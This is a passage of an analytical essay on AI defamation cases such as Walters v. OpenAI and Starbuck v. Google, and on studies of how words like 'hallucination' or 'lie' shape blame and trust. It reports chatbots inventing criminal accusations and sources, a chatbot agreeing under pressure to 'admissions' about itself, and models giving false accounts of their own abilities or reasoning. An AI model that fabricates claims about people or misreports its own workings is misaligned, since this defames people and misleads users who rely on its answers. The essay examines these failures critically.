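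On damages, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He couldn't get punitive damages because he hadn't asked for a retraction before suing. He said that asking would have been pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI couldn't take back in one chat what ChatGPT had written in another. Georgia law lets courts presume harm from some accusations, including accusations of crime, but on matters of public concern the plaintiff must first prove actual malice.

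### What a warning changes

A notice below Riehl's text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." OpenAI used its warnings to argue both that no reasonable reader would take the output as fact and that a company which warns its users isn't reckless. Walters thought the constant reminders instead proved that OpenAI knew it was circulating falsehoods. He compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by saying that it may not be true. He also cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

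A warning can weaken a claim, as "I guess" does, though "I guess that Walters embezzled the money" could still ruin him. But "I guess" applies to one claim, whereas the notice under the text box appeared with every reply, both when ChatGPT summarised the real complaint correctly and when it invented another. Riehl could learn from the notice that some replies would be wrong, but not which ones.

OpenAI cited several cases in which cautious wording had protected a speaker. In one, the writer had used phrases such as "we believe" and "could". Walters replied that these cases concerned opinions or predictions, whereas ChatGPT's output contained an unqualified accusation and only a generic disclaimer. He relied on a Georgia ruling that calling a book fiction doesn't protect its author if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing a real person.

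Walters seems right about the general principle, but the facts of his case didn't support him. ChatGPT had specifically told Riehl that it couldn't read the document, and Riehl had his own copy. A user who had no copy and saw only the notice at the bottom of the screen would have had much less reason to doubt the accusation. Goldman observes that if such disclaimers are always enough to avoid liability, lawsuits of this kind can't succeed.

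AEI welcomes the ruling because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what chatbots tell them. The ruling probably encourages warnings, which are easy to add. It less clearly encourages companies to reduce errors, since Walters lost partly because he brought no evidence about how much more OpenAI could have done to prevent them.

### Knowing that some claims are false

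Judge Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the reply to Riehl would probably be false. As AEI explains the ruling, actual malice required the company to be aware that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false, and knowing that ChatGPT might make mistakes wasn't enough.

Suppose a company knows that 5% of its chatbot's claims about people are false. Out of a million claims, it can expect about 50,000 to be false, but it should think that a claim picked at random from the million is probably true. The company therefore knows that it is spreading falsehoods without being aware of any particular claim that is probably false.

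The share of false claims may be far higher for certain requests. If a chatbot that can't open links summarises a linked document anyway, most of the summary is likely to be invented. A developer who knew that its system often did this would have good reason to distrust such a summary before anyone asked for one. It is unclear whether this would satisfy the test, because the developer still wouldn't know what the summary contained or who was accused in it.

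OpenAI also argued that Walters had to identify particular people at the company who acted with actual malice, and doubted that anyone could ever prove it for a computer's output. Walters objected that a company could then build "a machine that creates lies without human intervention" and escape liability. A public figure can get around the difficulty of proving actual malice by telling the company about the false claim and seeing whether its chatbot repeats it.

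### Starbuck v. Google

Judge Adams (2026) summarises Robby Starbuck's complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, says that in 2023 Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee began corresponding with him. Google later merged Bard into Gemini, its newer AI. In 2025 Google's legal department received two letters from him, dated 31 July and 12 August.

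His suit covers 22 outputs from Google's AI tools between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The earliest came two days after the second letter. The outputs included false accusations of sexual assault, a fictitious criminal record and a claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says the AI also invented sources for its claims. Google doesn't contend that any of the 22 outputs is true.

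Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, the judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in his favour. Delaware's rules ask only whether he could possibly win, not whether he probably will. On 24 July 2026 Adams rejected all three of Google's arguments:

- Google said that Starbuck hadn't identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. The judge noted that he had mentioned his children and colleagues, two people who had asked him about such claims, and a very large number of other users.
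- Google said that he hadn't shown actual malice. The judge pointed to his posts and letters, the AI's invented sources, and an "admission" by the AI that Google had built it to be biased.
- Google said that Tennessee law, unlike Delaware's, required him to allege actual damage. The judge held that he had done so by describing his emotional distress, including his fear of an attack on his family.

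The judge gave Starbuck the benefit of the doubt about the letters, which the judge hadn't seen and which predate all 22 outputs. The judge thought the letters might have identified the same false claims, perhaps from earlier conversations, and might have reached people at Google who could have fixed the problem. Google objected that Starbuck had written to its lawyers, not its engineers. The judge replied that lawyers might be among those responsible for policing the AI, and that there was hardly any case law on who counts as responsible for an AI's output.

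Courts treat fabrication as evidence of actual malice because a journalist who makes up a source knows that it doesn't exist. That inference is weaker when a language model makes up the source, because the people at the company may not know that it's invented.

Google relied heavily on Walters, but the two cases reached the judges in very different states.

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google |
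|---|---|---|
| Stage | After both sides had gathered evidence | Before either side had |
| Known or alleged readers | One journalist, who checked the claim | Many users, including two who asked Starbuck about it |
| Notice to the company | None before the lawsuit | Posts on X and two letters |
| Warnings | Evidence showed what Riehl had seen | No evidence of who saw what |
| Harm | Walters claimed none | Emotional distress |
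| Result | Judgment for OpenAI | Motion to dismiss denied |

The two states' laws also differ. Riehl's disbelief of the accusation counted against Walters in Georgia, but Delaware law doesn't require anyone to have believed it.

Google also asked the court to consider its warnings. Adams declined, because nothing in the record showed what they said or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Adams added that Google cited no case on how a warning affects a claim of intentional falsehood. A warning that a system makes mistakes would hardly excuse a company that published false statements intentionally.

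### The chatbot's "admissions"

Two of Starbuck's allegations rest on text that Google's AI generated about itself. He says its output included an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users, and an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this theory for proving actual malice "sensational," a word the judge also uses.

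Google pointed out that most of the complaint depicts the AI as constantly saying false things about Starbuck, yet Starbuck asks the court to believe the AI on this point. Google also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the claim about bias. Adams answered that dismissing the figure would require inferring that the AI never told the truth. It was at least possible, Adams reasoned, that the AI kept track of its users and had counted them correctly, and that it could examine its own design and had reported it accurately.

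The judge was applying a very low standard, and Google's objection isn't conclusive, since an unreliable source is sometimes right. But on their own, these replies are very weak evidence. A chatbot can't normally see other people's conversations unless its developer gives it access, and it can generate a seven-digit number as easily as a round one. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added two small numbers. A report about the motives of a company's executives would require knowledge that is much harder to get.

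The prompts matter too. A chatbot may agree that it is biased simply because a user pressed it to, just as ChatGPT said it could read a link after first saying it couldn't.

Both claims could be checked against evidence other than the AI's output. Google should have records that would help show how many people asked about Starbuck and what answers they got. If its staff did engineer a bias against him, there should be traces in the training data, the system's instructions or internal messages. The judge expected to return to the admission about bias once the two sides had gathered evidence.

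The opinion doesn't discuss whether a chatbot's reply can legally be an "admission". American courts often allow a party's own statements, or those of its agents, as evidence against it. But the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states follow closely, define a statement as an assertion by a person who intended it as one. If a chatbot's reply isn't a person's assertion, it is more like a reading from an instrument, and Starbuck would need to show that the instrument works. If the reply counts as Google's own statement, it looks more like an admission, though it would be odd for a company to admit something that none of its staff had decided to say.

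### Which concept of assertion each side needs

For the 22 accusations, Starbuck needs to show that readers would take the output as fact and that people at Google knew or suspected it was false. He doesn't need to show that the AI believed or intended anything. On his theory, Google lied through the AI, which is a simple form of proxy assertion. For the admissions, he needs the AI to be more like a witness, with access to the facts and some tendency to report them correctly.

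Google argues that reasonable readers wouldn't rely on the output, given its warnings, and that no one at the company had the state of mind required for fault. Together, these arguments imply that false accusations could reach many people without anyone having asserted them, which is the kind of gap Löhr describes. Mallory's make-believe account would support Google's first argument, but people who ask Starbuck whether an accusation is true don't seem to be treating the output as make-believe.

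Google hasn't had to defend this position in full. For this motion only, it assumed that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Adams took no view on that question. The ruling also leaves open what effect the warnings had and whose state of mind at Google matters.

In its three arguments, Google also didn't invoke Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) argues that Section 230 doesn't cover text that an AI generates.

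Other cases have added little law so far. Meta settled a similar suit by Starbuck in August 2025, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. In Wolf River Electric v. Google, a Minnesota solar company alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it.

### How much the word "hallucination" mattered

The word "hallucination" probably had little effect on either result. In Walters, OpenAI's expert witness used it for a kind of mistake that all major language models make, which helped present the false accusation as an industry-wide problem rather than one company's lapse. Walters used the same fact against OpenAI, arguing that a company that knows its system hallucinates knows it is spreading falsehoods. Both arguments would work equally well with the word "error". The judge rejected Walters's argument because of what the law requires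 a publisher to know.

In Starbuck, Adams uses "hallucinate" only to describe Walters's argument. Elsewhere Adams refers to false statements and misrepresentations, and in a few places to lies, but doesn't infer from those words that the AI intended to deceive anyone. The question left for later is still what people at Google knew.

Procedure explains much more of the difference between the two results. Both plaintiffs got past a motion to dismiss, and the Georgia court denied OpenAI's motion in Walters's case in January 2024. Walters lost 16 months later, on evidence that included his own testimony that he hadn't suffered any harm.

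## How the choice of word affects readers' trust and blame

The choice of word could matter more to ordinary readers than to judges, who apply legal tests whatever the lawyers call a chatbot's mistake. People who argue about these terms often assume that "hallucination" excuses companies, that "lying" moves blame from people to the machine, or that "bullshit" makes users more careful.

These claims would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give people the same report of a chatbot stating a wrong birthday, change only the word for what it did, and ask whom they blame and whether they would use the chatbot. No published experiment seems to do this with "hallucination", "error", "fabrication", "lie" and "bullshit". The closest experiments change who is speaking, how human the system sounds or how much a warning explains.

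A label can affect trust. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments, some of them fallacious, that were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both, or had no label. Among the 415 people who correctly identified their label, trust averaged 3.69 for "human" comments, 2.88 for "AI" comments and 2.71 for unlabelled comments. The last two figures didn't differ significantly. But these labels identified a comment's source, whereas "hallucination" and "error" both mark a claim as false, so swapping one for the other gives readers much less new information.

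### Calling it a lie

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people apply the word "lie" to machines. The 333 people in the analysis, all in the United States, read about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that the manager isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In half of the stories the manager had in fact gone out, so Ken's statement was accidentally true.

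| Share who said Ken lied | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| The statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| The statement was accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. Readers blamed the robot about as much as the human. In every version, roughly three-quarters or more said Ken intended to deceive the guest.

So people readily say that a robot lied when a story gives it the right state of mind. The birthday case has no such story, and Kneer didn't test a matching version, in which Ken has no idea where the manager is but says that she is out anyway. I expect fewer people would call that a lie. In an older experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, which Kneer describes, the speaker's disbelief was the strongest predictor of whether people called a statement a lie, and the statement's falsity was the weakest.

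*Can a Robot Lie?* also can't show how the word affects readers, because they chose it themselves after reading the story. They could blame only Ken, not the hotel or the robot's maker. Kneer worries that people who use robots to deceive others will get too little blame, and cites experiments he ran with Michael Stuart that found this.

Other research on blame gives the worry some support. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises an experiment with stories based on publicised AI failures. A moral violation in the story led participants to see more wrongdoing by the AI, but not by its programmers, its users or the organisation behind it. This doesn't mean that participants blamed those other parties less, since blame isn't a fixed amount divided among everyone involved.

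People may also judge some kinds of machine deception more harshly than ordinary lies. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports a study in which 498 people each read a story about one of three kinds. They rated a robot hiding an ability it has as the most deceptive, and approved of it least. A made-up birthday is closer to another kind, in which a robot suggests it has an ability it lacks, because the reply implies that the model knows the date. Each kind had only one story, so the ratings may partly reflect the particular stories.

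### "Hallucination" as an excuse

United Nations University objects that "hallucination" excuses developers and companies by presenting a fabrication as an almost charming human quirk. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* similarly warns that attributing agency to a program may shift blame away from its users and programmers. Both arguments depend on the assumption that human-like language makes people see the machine as an agent and therefore blame humans less.

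The best-known evidence about the effect of seeing AI as an agent comes from a 2020 study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues of how people divide credit and responsibility for AI-generated paintings. *Co-creation and ownership for AI radio* (2022) reports that people's existing views of AI as a tool or an agent were related to how they divided responsibility among the humans involved. When the researchers described the AI as an agent, participants gave it more responsibility for the painting, according to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020). *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) adds that some credit and responsibility moved from the artist to the technology's developer.

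That last result counts against the claim that agent-like language excuses companies, because the developer's share of the credit went up while the share of the artist who used the system went down. If the same thing happened with chatbots, calling Air Canada's chatbot an agent might have shifted blame from the airline to whoever built the software. But credit for a painting may work differently from blame for a false statement.

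Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited articles about language models and recommendation systems to describe the systems in more or less human terms. One version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". In the main comparison, 718 participants each read seven or eight pages. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for harms, such as a customer arriving at a closed restaurant because its chatbot gave the wrong hours. On average, they ranked the user as most responsible and the AI as least.

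The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which here is

BF₀₁ = P(results | no effect) / P(results | some effect)

A Bayes factor above 3 in favor of no effect counts as moderate evidence. The Bayes factors were 6.7 for the user's rank, 6.4 for the developer's and 7.3 for the AI's. Someone who started with even odds should now be about 86% confident that the wording had no effect on the developer's rank, since 6.4 / 7.4 ≈ 0.86. For the articles about language models alone, only the developer's Bayes factor, 4.9, was above 3.

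This is the strongest evidence against the claim that human-like language excuses companies, but it has two weaknesses. A ranking can't show whether people blamed everyone less, which is one way a word could excuse a company. The rankings may also be hard to change. As a check, another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became much more negative about AI's effect on society, but the evidence favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers. The check therefore shows that reading in a single session can change opinions about AI, but not that it can change judgements of responsibility.

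The experiment also varied many verbs and phrases at once, but not the name for a false output. So the claim about the word "hallucination" is untested, though the closest evidence leans against the "excuse" claim. Readers who blame the machine may still want a company to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

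### Whether "bullshit" makes people careful

Hicks, Humphries and Slater hoped the word "bullshit" would put students off, and Routledge feared it would distort university policy. A more general reason for using the word, given in Scientific American, is that calling ChatGPT a bullshit machine makes people less likely to attribute human features to it.

Avoiding human terms for chatbots would help if seeing a chatbot as human made people trust it too much. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reviews a large body of research in which human-like names, faces and conversational styles increased trust. But these are features of the product, and describing a product in human terms seems to matter less. Hou and colleagues report that a 2024 experiment by Nanna Inie and colleagues found no overall effect of such descriptions on trust. More trust also doesn't always mean less care. In an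 experiment with a difficult quiz, people helped by a polite chatbot were modestly better at detecting its invented answers than people helped by a neutral one.

"Bullshit" might work as a short, rude warning. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared longer warnings with the usual one-line notice among 500 American adults. Everyone saw the same five conversations about health. One group saw them with the notice "AI can make mistakes", and the other groups first read a set of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad reply. Some sets were specific to health, and some also explained how language models work.

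Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the notice and 2.73 with the cards, a small-to-medium effect (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered trust further (d = −0.26). Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect (d = −0.21, p = 0.071), which casts doubt on the expectation that the word "bullshit" will make people careful by conveying how chatbots work.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence averaged 3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues also didn't measure whether participants checked answers. Their results therefore show that a detailed warning can reduce trust, but not that it makes people careful, since a user who distrusts every birthday will also reject the correct ones.

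*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. The distinction is useful because a rude word could easily make readers more sceptical without leading them to check another source.

A concrete example may affect readers' trust more than any name for the problem. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a large one. A few of those who reported a large decrease hadn't known about the problem, and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example. "Damn, now I have even less trust," one wrote. These are self-reports, so they are weak evidence of what participants did afterwards.

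### Doubt expressed in the answer

The evidence that wording changes behaviour is better for hedges on single answers, such as "I'm not sure, but".

In September 2023, researchers gave 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group had no AI. The others saw replies from an AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of these groups, half the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). Participants could look things up. The table shows the estimated share of questions they answered correctly.

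| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged reply | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged reply | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged reply | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged reply | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges helped people resist wrong answers, but people with no AI still did better on those questions. The hedges also made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, so whether they help overall depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong. Let w be that share. Taking the estimates at face value, a first-person hedge raises average accuracy only if

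8.4w > 3.0(1 − w), or w > 26%

The same calculation gives about 43% for the impersonal hedge. These thresholds are rough because the breakdown was exploratory and the estimates are imprecise, but they show why hedging every reply would be a poor remedy for a mostly accurate model. The researchers added hedges to right and wrong answers alike. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should work better.

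How an AI's uncertainty is shown also affects how much people rely on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens increased overall agreement with the AI. Showing it for the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty. A user could take the absence of a warning beside "03-07" as a reason not to check the date. That would be a mistake with many models, since *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty.

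### An experiment that changes only the word

To test the three claims, researchers could write a short news story in which an airline's chatbot invents a refund rule and a customer loses money. The story would have six versions, differing only in the phrase used for what the chatbot did: hallucinated, made an error, fabricated the rule, lied, bullshitted or gave a false answer. Readers would rate how much blame the chatbot, its developer, the airline and the customer each deserve, using separate scales to avoid the problem with rankings. They would also say how much compensation each company should pay.

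To measure how careful people are, researchers could ask the same participants to return a few days later and take a quiz with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. The researchers would record how often participants looked things up and which of the chatbot's answers they accepted.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination" excuses companies | Untested, and the nearest evidence leans against it | Less blame or compensation from the companies than after "error" |
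| "Lying" moves blame to the machine | Untested, though people do blame robots for lies | More blame for the chatbot and less for the companies than after "error" |
| "Bullshit" makes users careful | Untested, though detailed warnings reduce trust | Users accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones |

The experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

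n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

readers. An effect as large as that of Zhou and colleagues' cards would need about 80 readers per version. One word in a news story will probably do much less than a set of cards. If its effect is 0.2, each version needs about 390 readers, or roughly 2,350 in total, and more if the researchers correct for making several comparisons.

"Lied" implies that the chatbot knew the right answer and withheld it, so readers who blame the chatbot more when they see the word might be responding sensibly to that information. Half of the stories could therefore add that engineers had found no sign that the chatbot knew the real rule. If "lied" still increased blame for the chatbot in those stories, the word would be affecting readers even though they had been told there was no evidence for what it usually implies.
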